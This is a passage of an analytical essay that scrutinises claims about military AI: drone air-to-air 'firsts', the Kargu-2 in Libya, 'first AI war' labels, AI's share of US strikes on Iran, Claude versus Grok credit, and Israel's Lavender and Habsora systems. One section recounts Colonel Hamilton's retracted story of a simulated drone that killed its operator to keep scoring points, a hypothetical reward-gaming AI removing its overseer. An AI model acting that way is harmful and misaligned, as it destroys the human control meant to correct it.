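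The qualifier "beyond-visual-range" describes a more substantial advance than the other one does, because a drone needs a capable radar and fire-control system to use such a missile. But the phrase refers to the type of missile, not how far away the target was, and Baykar's release does not give that distance.

The US Air Force, by contrast, barely publicised the Reaper's kill. Pawlyk (2018), in *MQ-9 Gets First Air-to-Air Kill*, reported that a colonel mentioned it in an interview ten months later as "something that's unclassified but not well known". Announced firsts are thus an unreliable guide to the order of events, and even specialists can lose track. In February 2026, The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) stated that no drone was known to have fired an air-to-air missile before the Kızılelma. The same month, the Turkish missile maker Roketsan claimed the first air-to-air interception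 by an armed drone, for a shot from another Baykar aircraft. Binnie, in *Akinci UAV shoots down aerial target with Eren missile*, pointed out that Roketsan had ignored Baykar's own claim from November.

Competition encourages such claims. Boeing had said that its MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone would fire a missile in December 2025, and The War Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) suggested that Turkey may have wanted to upstage Boeing. After the Ghost Bat hit its target on 8 December, Boeing (2025) claimed the first air-to-air engagement by an "autonomous aircraft" with "an AIM-120 missile". Naming the American missile excluded the Turkish test. At the same time, the Australian government announced about $930 million for the Ghost Bat and related work, according to The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

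### The aircraft's achievement and the AI's

Baykar's release on the missile shot does not mention AI or autonomy. According to the company, the drone's own radar detected and tracked the target, and the missile hit it. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* describes a series of trials from mid-November that added an infrared sensor, then the radar and the missile. The engineering was impressive and fast, as the drone first flew with the missile only ten days before the shot.

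It is unclear how much the drone decided for itself. The Aviationist (2025) wrote that its exact autonomous capabilities "are not known" and assumed that it could at least taxi, take off, follow a set route and land. Five crewed F-16s took part in the test, and a data link to the drone was active during the engagement. The War Zone asked whether the F-16s or a ground station had controlled the drone, and whether the F-16s might have supplied the targeting data. Baykar's account, if accurate, explains where the targeting data came from but not who controlled the drone. The Strategist thought somebody in an F-16 most likely authorised the shot, because neither Baykar nor the air force would have wanted to loosen control in a first test. Militarnyi's *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile* reported that the drone "independently detected and engaged"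 its target, but "independently" was justified at most for the radar.

The division of labour is clearer for the Ghost Bat. According to The Strategist, the crew of a Super Hornet fighter found, identified and tracked the target. The Ghost Bat used their data to manoeuvre into position and fired after an operator on a third aircraft gave permission. Boeing said this demonstrated "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* called the drone "semi-autonomous". The magazine's term fits better, because people searched for the target and decided to fire.

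An American drone's live missile launch in July 2026 involved more autonomy than the Kızılelma's shot but an easier target. According to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), a machine-written summary, the YFQ-44A located and targeted a "digital threat" by itself, then fired under human supervision. The missile had no physical aircraft to hit, so the launch proved less about the weapon than the Kızılelma's shot did, though probably more about the software.

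### In defence of qualified firsts

Engineers have good reasons to mark these events. Ekşi explains in *Bayraktar KIZILELMA Makes Historic BVR Air-to-Air Strike* that a drone's fire-control system must work out the launch geometry, the target's closing speed and the zone from which the target cannot escape, tasks that a pilot and a mission computer normally share. The data link also has to hold during the missile's flight, because losing it makes the guidance worse. None of this requires a program that learns or makes tactical judgments, but most earlier drones could not do it. The engineers behind the U-2 flight had also found a way to give an experimental program full use of one system while keeping it away from the rest of the aircraft, which makes later experiments safer.

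Qualifiers can also be an honest way to specify what was new. Militarnyi's headline accurately credits the Kızılelma with the first successful use of a medium-range air-to-air missile by a drone. Even "AIM-120" is useful to an air force that already owns AIM-120s and is considering a Ghost Bat. Anyone announcing a narrow first can make it clear by putting the decisive qualifier in the headline and naming the closest precedent. Baykar published an accurate narrow claim but instead denied any precedent, telling readers that no other unmanned aircraft had fired an air-to-air missile.

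### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known "first" in military AI came from a United Nations panel of experts, not a government or a company. In March 2021, the panel reported on the civil war in Libya, including an offensive a year earlier against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In a passage that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

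The story reached the general press about two months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that, if confirmed, this would probably be the first known case of a machine-learning weapon "being used to kill". The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more careful, and noted that the panel had not reported any casualties from the drone. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew attention to the passage, had also made his claim conditional on whether "anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", as GPB quoted him. The Axios and Times headlines both contained "may", but a reader who forgot that word would remember the story as the first killing by an autonomous robot.

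The panel did not establish that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. The word "or" in its report leaves open whether ordinary remote-controlled drones or Kargu-2s attacked the troops. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not show that any of them had done so. An article in The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but in context it most naturally refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder still to attribute losses to one weapon. The panel's job was to monitor sanctions, so who had sent the drones to Libya mattered more to it than how they chose their targets.

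The claim depends heavily on the qualifier "machine-learning". Without it, a much earlier example is Israel's Harpy, a 1980s weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. A land mine also counts on a broad definition of an autonomous weapon. But checking the qualifier is of limited use here because the event itself is uncertain. The report is decent evidence that a drone with an autonomous mode was in use in Libya in 2020. It is not known whether that mode killed anyone there, and as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same under manual control.

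STM, the manufacturer, had encouraged the more dramatic reading. Its 2021 description said the drone had "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." After the headlines, its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, and later product descriptions emphasised human control. The two accounts may be compatible if the software can follow a person but needs approval to strike. They also suited different audiences, because autonomy helps to sell a drone but a reputation for killing without orders can lose its maker export licences and customers. The later account therefore deserves about as much caution as the earlier one, and neither is evidence of how Libyan or Turkish operators used the drone.

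### The drone that turned on its operator

Exaggerations do not always help the people who make them. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a conference in London a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites, but whose operator sometimes told it not to attack. DroneXL (2023) presented the simulation as real and quoted him as saying, "So what did it do? It killed the operator."

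No such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to The War Zone. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". He still considered the outcome plausible, and the reasoning is sound, because a badly designed score can reward a program for removing a person who stands in the way. But the story gave the public an inflated idea of what the Air Force's software had already done.

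Hamilton's story also made the Air Force look reckless, which is probably why so many people believed it. Readers sensibly give more weight to an admission that hurts the speaker's own side, and an officer in charge of testing AI seemed to have no reason to invent one. This helps readers avoid being misled by deliberate boasting, but not by a hypothetical story told carelessly. Hamilton may also have wanted to give his audience a vivid warning, even if it embarrassed his employer.

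The Air Force would have had reason to deny the story whether or not the simulation took place, so the denial alone proves little. But nobody has produced any evidence that it did. The correction came within days of the headlines, whereas nearly five years passed before GAO published its findings on the contractors' flattering account of the 1997 missile-defence test. Organisations have a reason to quickly correct exaggerations that embarrass them, but those that help them may last until an outsider investigates.

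## "First AI war" and the share of results owed to AI

Baykar and Boeing each needed several qualifiers to describe their firsts, but the phrase "first AI war" has none. "AI" can mean a program that ranks targets, the homing software in a drone or a chatbot that summarizes reports, and nobody has settled how much of it a war must involve to count. Many readers will also take the phrase to mean that AI greatly influenced the fighting, not just that it was used.

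### One label for several wars

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called their 2021 campaign in Gaza, Operation Guardian of the Walls, the first AI war because they had relied heavily on machine learning. A senior officer said at the time that new technology had been "a force multiplier for the entire IDF", according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2025 a former senior officer who had helped design the IDF's digital transformation told the same newspaper that the first AI war was the one Israel was then fighting in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran. He had in mind a network that gathers data from many sensors, identifies targets and quickly passes them to the forces best able to strike them.

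The Media Line, a news agency, used the label more loosely in an article for The Jerusalem Post about the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Its examples included tunnel detection, interceptor missiles, facial recognition, small drones, tanks, cyber defence and the fake images that Israel's opponents spread online. Some of the praise came from executives whose companies make such products, but Doron Feldman, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, thought AI was still far from revolutionizing the battlefield.

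The war in Ukraine fits the label in another sense, because AI guides some of the weapons themselves. The American defence analyst John Arquilla explains in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that Ukraine builds thousands more drones than it has trained operators, so one person often guides several drones to the battle area and identifies targets before AI takes over for the final attack. AI can also finish an attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link.

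When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, attention turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude. Three days later, in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Angelo (2026) wrote in Fortune that bombs could now fall "faster than the speed of thought". The Decoder claimed more narrowly that the US military was using advanced generative AI on a large scale in combat for the first time. That claim is easier to test. "Generative" excludes the Israeli campaign of 2021, and "on a large scale" excludes the American raid a few weeks before the war, in which the military captured Venezuela's president and reportedly also used Claude.

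These wars involved different AI technologies, not successive steps in one. Better target lists in Gaza show little about whether a Ukrainian drone can find a tank despite jamming, and neither shows how well a language model helps a headquarters in Florida.

### The Israeli target figures

In Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, Tel Aviv University researcher Liran Antebi said the IDF had revealed that it produced 200 "quality" targets in 12 days, which previously took a year. This is the best-known figure from 2021. Another figure in circulation for the same operation is reportedly 100 new targets a day, which would come to 1,200 over 12 days, six times the number Antebi cited.

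Both figures could be right. The 100 may describe the best day rather than the average, or the software may have proposed 100 targets a day, of which analysts accepted about one in six as "quality" targets. Outsiders cannot reconcile the figures unless the IDF publishes what it counted, so for now neither can be treated as a measured rate of AI output.

The starting points differ too. Antebi's account implies that the IDF used to find 200 such targets a year, whereas the former officer said that it found only 50 to 100 in 2009. With AI, he said, it found 400 new targets on some days and hit half of them the same day. Going from 200 a year to 200 in 12 days is a 30-fold gain. Going from 50 to 100 a year to 400 in a day is a gain of about 1,500 to 2,900 times, but only because this compares the best days of one period with the yearly total of another. An army also finds more targets in wartime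 whatever software it uses, because it assigns more people and aircraft to the search and because an enemy reveals its positions when it fires rockets.

The former officer also made a much bolder claim, that at least 5,000 more Israeli soldiers would have died without these capabilities. That number depends on how the war would have gone without them, and he did not explain how he had estimated this. He had a reason to praise the system because he had helped build it, and he had little to lose if he was wrong because the newspaper did not name him.

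### The missing comparison

An attribution claim can be checked only with two numbers: the result with AI, N₁, and the result that the same forces would have achieved without it, N₀. The share of the result owed to AI is

(N₁ − N₀) / N₁

Officials usually publish the results a force achieved with AI (N₁) and leave out what it would have achieved without AI (N₀). If a force struck 1,000 targets with AI and would have struck 900 without it, AI accounts for 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. A reader who sees only the total may credit AI with all of it.

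The phrase "without AI" also needs a definition. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System replaced eight or nine separate systems with a single screen, and much of that work is ordinary data integration. In his May 2026 testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged that the world's best image-recognition models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" and that the real breakthrough was to build technology around the way people make decisions. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* calls it a mistake to describe Maven as an "AI targeting system", since only some of its components are AI. A headquarters that kept the shared screen but lost the AI models might still work much faster than one in 2003.

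Speeding up one step of a process speeds up the whole by a smaller factor. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the traditional targeting process. A commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and places not to strike, specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for aircrews. According to CSIS, an unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold gain. Suppose these gains combine to make work 50 times as fast, but only in the search for information, which used to take six of the ten hours spent on a target. Those six hours would shrink to about seven minutes, but the other four would remain, so the whole job would be only about 2.4 times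 as fast.

More targets also don't always mean more strikes. Suppose an air force can strike 400 targets a day, and AI raises the number of new targets it finds each day from 100 to 1,000. If it starts the war with no list of targets, its daily strikes rise from 100 to 400, a fourfold gain from a tenfold increase in new targets. If it starts with a list of 4,000, it could strike 400 a day for about 13 days without AI, so AI adds no strikes in that period. After that, AI accounts for 75% of strikes.

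Some exercises do include a comparison with work done without AI. In 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, according to CSIS. Common Dreams described a US Air Force exercise in which an AI system was more than 100 times as fast as people, and 97% of its plans were tactically viable, compared with 48% of theirs. These results are good evidence that AI can save a great deal of labour. But if the Pentagon could have found another 2,000 staff for a war, Maven's benefit would have been to free people for other work, and the number of targets struck might have been about the same without it.

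### The American air campaign against Iran

According to the headline figures, the US struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The pace was very uneven. The daily figures below combine official totals with estimates from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* and a US Central Command fact sheet reported in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026).

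| Period | US targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Days 2 and 3 | About 700 | About 350 |
| After day 10, as estimated in the fourth week | Not given as a total | 300–500 |
| All 38 days | About 13,000 | 342 |

On the first day, American forces worked from a target list that Central Command had kept for years. The record day therefore depended more on earlier planning, and less on finding new targets quickly, than any later day. AI may have helped build or update the list, since Maven can also produce targets before a war, but staff with months to prepare have less need for software that works in seconds.

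In its explainer on Maven, CSIS called the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, which would imply an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Admiral Cooper of Central Command, in a video reported by The Times of Israel, described the first 24 hours as "nearly double the scale" of the opening day of strikes on Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, the United States struck more than 500 in a day 14 years before Project Maven began. Both comparisons can be true only if they measure different things, such as targets struck from a prepared list and new targets that staff could process in a day.

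Weapons and aircraft explain much of the later pace of strikes. At first Central Command was probably sparing with long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. The bombing intensified between days 7 and 10 because Iran's air defences had weakened enough for American aircraft to fly in and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. The pace then settled as aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thought that new targets probably came more slowly as the original list ran out, because staff have to identify and verify each target and plan the strike. AI could have made the largest difference at this stage, although the headlines credited it mainly with the first day.

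A rough calculation shows how much depends on the unpublished number. Suppose that without AI the United States would still have struck 1,000 targets on the first day, and then a fixed number on each of the other 37 days.

| Daily strikes without AI after day 1 | Total without AI | Share of 13,000 owed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12,100 | 7% |
| 200 | 8,400 | 35% |
| 100 | 4,700 | 64% |

The three rates are invented, and public evidence does not rule out any of them. The Pentagon could narrow the range by disclosing how many of the 13,000 targets were already on its list on 27 February and how many of the rest were first detected by AI. Neither number would reveal how the software works, but a rival might learn something about the quality of prewar American intelligence.

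Stanley's testimony to Congress did not allow for such a range. He wrote that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets", which is the total for the whole campaign. He also wrote that they had cut targeting times from "days into seconds", and a page later that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from "weeks to hours". There are 86,400 seconds in a day and 168 hours in a week, so the first gain is far larger than the second. The two claims may refer to different tasks, but he did not specify which. His office runs Maven, and he told the same committee that the necessary investments would be "significant".

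"Enabled" is a convenient verb for such a claim because it can mean either that the strikes would have been impossible without Maven or only that Maven was one of many things the forces used, like jet fuel. Stanley told a technology conference that month that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That wording is easier to defend because it implies use but not necessity.

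### Targets listed, targets struck and effects achieved

AI contributes most directly to the list of targets. A listed target is a proposal that staff may reject or never get to. A struck target is one that a weapon has hit, and an effect is a change in what the enemy can do. The Israeli figures from 2021 count listed targets, while the American figures from 2026 count strikes, so comparing them cannot show whether AI improved between the two wars.

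Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that a White House summary of 8 April sorted the American strikes by type, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These categories describe what American forces aimed at, not how much they destroyed. The totals also depend on what counts as a target. According to Medill News Service, Cooper told senators in May that his forces had used 13,629 munitions, barely more than one per target. Central Command may therefore have counted a large base with ten aiming points as ten targets.

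Officials disagreed sharply about the effects. The Washington Post reported that, according to a confidential CIA assessment, Iran still had more than three-quarters of its pre-war missiles and mobile launchers. If that estimate was roughly right, six weeks of record bombing had destroyed no more than about a quarter of the force it was meant to destroy. Cooper told the senators that the figures in public reports were "not accurate" and that Iran's defence industry had shrunk by 90%, but the loss of factories would not disprove the survival of missiles already in storage. The Israeli military had reported in March that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action, though some of them may have returned to service later.

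The number of targets struck also includes mistaken strikes. An office that credits its software with all the successes cannot consistently exclude it from the failures. If Maven enabled every American strike, it enabled the one that hit a school in Minab on the first day, which officials attributed to human error.

### Twenty billion tokens

A Pentagon spokesperson also told Breaking Defense that staff use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens on one day during the war. A token is a word or a piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. Breaking Defense wrongly described tokens as mathematical operations; a model performs a vast number of operations for each token. The summary below the article's headline gave the one-day peak as "20 billion tokens a day", which a reader could easily take for the average.

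The growth figures depend just as heavily on what the Pentagon chose to measure. From one month to the next, usage rose 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones. The peak daily token count rose 4,425%, to about 45 times its previous level. Someone who wanted to impress an audience would quote the last figure, although a single day of heavy automated processing could produce it.

In a court declaration in June, Stanley gave a lower figure of nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. He equated this to 1.5 billion words or up to six million pages, according to C4ISRNET. At the same ratio of words to tokens, the wartime peak was about 15 billion words. That is 300,000 words in one day for each of the 50,000 users Stanley reported to Congress, far more than anyone could read, so software must have processed most of the text without a person looking at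 it.

Token counts roughly measure how much the military uses AI models, but not what that use achieves. If an analyst asks a model to summarize 100 reports of 5,000 words each, the model reads about 670,000 tokens whether the summary reveals a hidden launcher, repeats what the analyst knew or contains a serious error. A badly designed program that reads the same reports five times uses five times as many tokens for the same answer, and improving it may lower the count. Military staff also use the models for work that has little to do with strikes, such as recruitment. When Breaking Defense asked what this activity had produced in Iran, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

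Usage does show that people had access to the software and found it worth opening, which a demonstration cannot. But user numbers should still be read with care. Palantir, which builds Maven, claimed that its user base had doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applied that rate to a report of 20,000 users in May 2025 and got roughly 80,000 for May 2026. Stanley's figure for that month was "over 50 thousand".

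### From Claude to Grok

In the first week of the war, reporters credited a particular model, Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post, whose report appears in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), linked the first day's 1,000 targets to Maven and Claude. Responsible Statecraft cited sources who had told Bloomberg that Claude was central to Maven, and others who had told the Post that the Pentagon would keep Claude until it found a replacement. By then the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

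Three months later, Stanley gave the credit to a competitor, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In April the civil-rights organisation NAACP had sued xAI for running 27 gas turbines in Mississippi without an air-pollution permit. The turbines power a data centre that trains xAI's model, Grok. In mid-June the Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked the court to let the government join the case and then to dismiss it. According to ESG Dive, Stanley stated in a supporting sworn declaration that Grok's integration with Maven had "enabled" American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the Iran campaign.

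Cooper had given the same numbers in his early March video, saying that American forces had struck "nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions". He did not name a model. FlightGlobal gave the period as the first 100 hours and attributed the strikes to American and Israeli forces together, probably mistakenly, because Central Command counted 1,700 American targets after 72 hours and Israel had struck more than 750 others on the first day alone. The June declaration therefore credited Grok with what appears to be the entire American bombing effort of the first four days, including the day for which reporters had credited Claude.

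Journalists who quoted the declaration differed over what had "enabled" the strikes. ESG Dive credited Grok's integration with Maven, while Common Dreams credited the Grok model. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* credited Maven itself and treated Grok's contribution to efficiency as a separate claim. All agree that Stanley connected Grok with the strikes, but C4ISRNET noted that he did not explain what operators had used it for.

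There is considerable evidence that Claude was the main language model in Maven at the time. Five days before the war, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. In March Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" be integrated with other language models. In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily have switched on other models, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). CSIS wrote the same month that Anthropic had so far powered Maven's language-model functions, and that it was unclear which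 other companies' models, if any, would follow.

However, Michael's statements varied with the setting. MeriTalk reported that he had told a defence conference that losing Claude would cause minimal disruption, because the department was already adopting alternatives. xAI had held a Pentagon contract since 2025, so its engineers may have begun work on classified systems well before the February agreement. Grok could therefore have done some tasks in Maven during the first four days while Claude did most of them.

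Both accounts can be true if each means only that a model was in use, but not if each means that the strikes depended mainly on that model. Most likely, the declaration combined two defensible statements, that Grok is now part of Maven and that Maven helped with 2,000 strikes, in a way that gave Grok the credit for Maven's help. Grok may instead have already had a substantial role that nobody mentioned in March, but this is less likely because the Pentagon had good reason at the time to show that it could manage without Anthropic.

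The lawsuit gave the government a strong reason to make Grok sound important. Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, describes the motion as part of an aggressive new strategy to protect the electricity supply of data centres from such suits. Stanley was under oath, but the key verb, "enabled", was vague enough that he ran little risk of a penalty. He also argued that Grok was one of only four advanced commercial models able to support national security work. That makes such models sound scarce, but it weakens the claim that the strikes depended on Grok. If another model could have done the same job, N₀ is almost as high as N₁ and Grok's share is close to zero. Stanley did say that Grok had features no other model offered, but he did not connect them to the strikes.

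The earlier credit to Claude may have been too generous as well. Defense One, drawing on the work of Shashank Joshi of The Economist, described Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. Klare gave Claude a larger role, writing that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by importance. On either account, Maven would have kept many of its functions without Claude, although operators would have had to do more steps by hand.

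### A faster campaign and a disputed result

There is a fairly good case that AI raised the tempo of the war, probably adding strikes and almost certainly saving labour. RUSI wrote that the United States had never in its modern history carried out precision strikes at this rate, which was "seemingly enabled" by the widespread use of AI. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the technology had played a critical role. RUSI was right to say "seemingly", given the prepared list and the earlier record in Iraq. But a military that can do with 20 people what once took 2,000 is very likely to plan faster, and the pace held up for weeks after the original list had begun to run out.

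In August 2026, Arquilla judged the campaign by its outcome and called it another failure of strategic air power, "even AI-aided". He argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself. The United States flattened cities in North Korea and dropped a greater tonnage of bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany, but won neither war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out for weeks until American aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. Air Force generals and Pentagon officials told him they hoped AI would solve this problem. In his view it did not, because the bombing failed to make Iran submit.

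The Stimson Center similarly concluded that air and missile strikes had not produced the results Washington sought. Cooper disagreed, and told senators that his command had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. Part of the disagreement is about the objectives. Cooper listed Iran's missiles, drones and navy, while President Trump said that only keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon mattered, and Arquilla asked whether Iran gave in.

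In April, when the war could still have gone either way, Arquilla (2026) had already written in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* that air power was failing. His explanation also rests on campaigns from long before modern AI. If bombing alone rarely makes a government submit, the outcome in Iran is weak evidence about the quality of the software, since even a perfect targeting system might have produced the same result. Just Security adds that the United States used a naval blockade, sanctions and diplomacy against Iran as well, and that crediting or blaming air power alone would be "an analytical misstep".

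One of his calculations is also misleading. He divides a day by about 500 targets and concludes that each received just under three minutes of analysis, which would be true only if a single team examined the targets one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours for each. The public does not know how many teams there were, so neither figure is evidence of how carefully anyone checked a target.

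Arquilla thinks military AI has proved its worth in Ukraine's drones, where it supports troops in battle, and in maintenance and logistics. But he objects to the belief that faster bombing will succeed where slower bombing did not. Joshi makes a related criticism of the Iran campaign, which he sees as operationally excellent but lacking a mechanism to connect the targets with the aims of the war.

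The two assessments are compatible, since the number of strikes can rise without bringing victory any closer. The extra strikes may also matter less than the average one, because planners usually put the most valuable fixed sites at the top of their lists and AI adds targets after those lists run out. Mobile missile launchers are an important exception, because they move too often for any pre-war list and a few minutes can decide whether a strike finds them. They are a better test of AI's contribution than the total of 13,000, but the main public evidence about them is a leaked CIA estimate that Cooper disputes.

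## Understatement, from hidden capabilities to "humans always decide"

Officials who credit AI with thousands of strikes sometimes describe the same software to other audiences as a minor aid. Militaries and suppliers can hide that a system exists, or understate how well it performs or how much of a decision it makes. Armies mostly hide a system to keep the enemy from finding a countermeasure. A supplier wants its product to seem powerful before a sale, but may play down its performance after a failure, when large claims would invite blame. Understating the machine's share in a decision helps a military avoid legal and political trouble, because the laws of war place duties on people, and a commander who let software choose whom to kill would struggle to defend doing so.

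The motives often coincide. A military that calls its targeting software a simple database tells both the enemy and a court less about how the software works.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help find fixed targets such as buildings, and another called Lavender to help identify people. The Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call described Habsora in late 2023 and Lavender in April 2024, in reports that relied on unnamed intelligence officers. Habsora could "generate" targets almost automatically, according to an extract in Longreads (2023), and a former officer said it enabled a "mass assassination factory".

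In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that he was male (Longreads (2024)). According to Informed Comment (2024), officers justified this by citing a manual check of several hundred names, which reportedly found 90% of them correct.

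At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would not have caught the mistake when the person was a man.

The 90% figure is also a poor guide to who died. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, Israeli military data indicate that five of every six Palestinians killed by Israeli forces in Gaza up to May 2025 were civilians. That is compatible with a list that is 90% correct. If 100 strikes killed 90 militants, 10 people wrongly marked as militants and 440 bystanders, 83% of the dead would be civilians. Many deaths in Gaza had nothing to do with Lavender, so its error rate cannot be calculated from the civilian share.

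The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the reports, telling the Guardian on 3 April 2024 that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a longer statement that June, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that Habsora "suggests" objects that may deserve an analyst's attention. It said the analyst must examine the suggestion independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

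Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF was describing its rules and the officers how they worked in practice. Under those rules, an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds has reviewed it. The denial that any AI identifies operatives is much harder to reconcile with 37,000 marked suspects, unless "identify" means only the formal act that the rules reserve for an analyst. The IDF could answer the officers by publishing how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected, but it has published neither.

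The IDF had described its tools differently in November 2023, when it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview in the AI Incident Database with Yuval Abraham, who wrote the reports. In June 2024 it wrote that the tools could not "select or generate targets on their own". Both statements can be true, since a tool may produce targets with an analyst's help. But a fast supply of targets would have sounded reassuring to Israelis a few weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October, whereas by June the IDF was answering accusations that it had broken international law.

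### Was such a capable system likely?

In early 2024, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, argued in its article *Israel’s Targeting AI* that the press had probably overrated Habsora. To do what the reports described, the software would have to take in data in many formats, judge how far to trust each item, combine it with existing records and produce a usable target, perhaps with an estimate of civilian deaths. That would put it "miles beyond" anything else armed forces had deployed for such work. He also argued that commanders distrust military AI and would therefore want several people to cross-check each result, which would offset some of the time saved. He thought it much more likely that the software pointed to areas of interest and people created the targets.

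The NZ Herald later reported that analysts vetted Habsora's recommendations, which fits Sylvia's account of a human role. But it also reported that the IDF turned to Habsora when its prewar list of targets ran low, and that the tool could quickly generate hundreds more. Supplying targets is a larger contribution than pointing to areas of interest.

The institutional reason has held up less well. In July 2024, Sylvia wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reporting on Lavender had "challenged many assumptions". He now thought the large number of targets suggested that people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each one. He added that nobody could verify the reports without access to the systems. In *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) classed both tools as decision support and concluded that the IDF was using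 them to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

Sylvia's first argument assumed that commanders would demand a very reliable machine before relying on it. But an army that accepts one wrong name in ten and reviews each name in seconds can use a much cruder one. He may therefore have been right that the software was less sophisticated than the reports implied, even if it greatly influenced who died. Evidence that a program is mediocre does not show that people are making the decisions.

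### How a true assurance can understate

According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Cooper said in his March 2026 video that people "will always make final decisions" just before he praised AI's speed. No public evidence contradicts this assurance, but it covers only the final decision.

Suppose software screens 10,000 buildings and puts 100 of them in front of an officer, who approves 95. A person makes the final decision on every strike, but the software has ruled out 9,900 buildings that nobody looked at and chosen the images and summaries the officer relies on. The officer can correct the software's mistake if it proposes a house, but not if it leaves out a missile store.

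Short reviews reduce the human share further. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are mistakes. Officers with an hour to review each target might catch 80 of the mistakes, while officers with a minute might catch 10. People make all the final decisions in both cases, so Cooper's sentence would be true of both.

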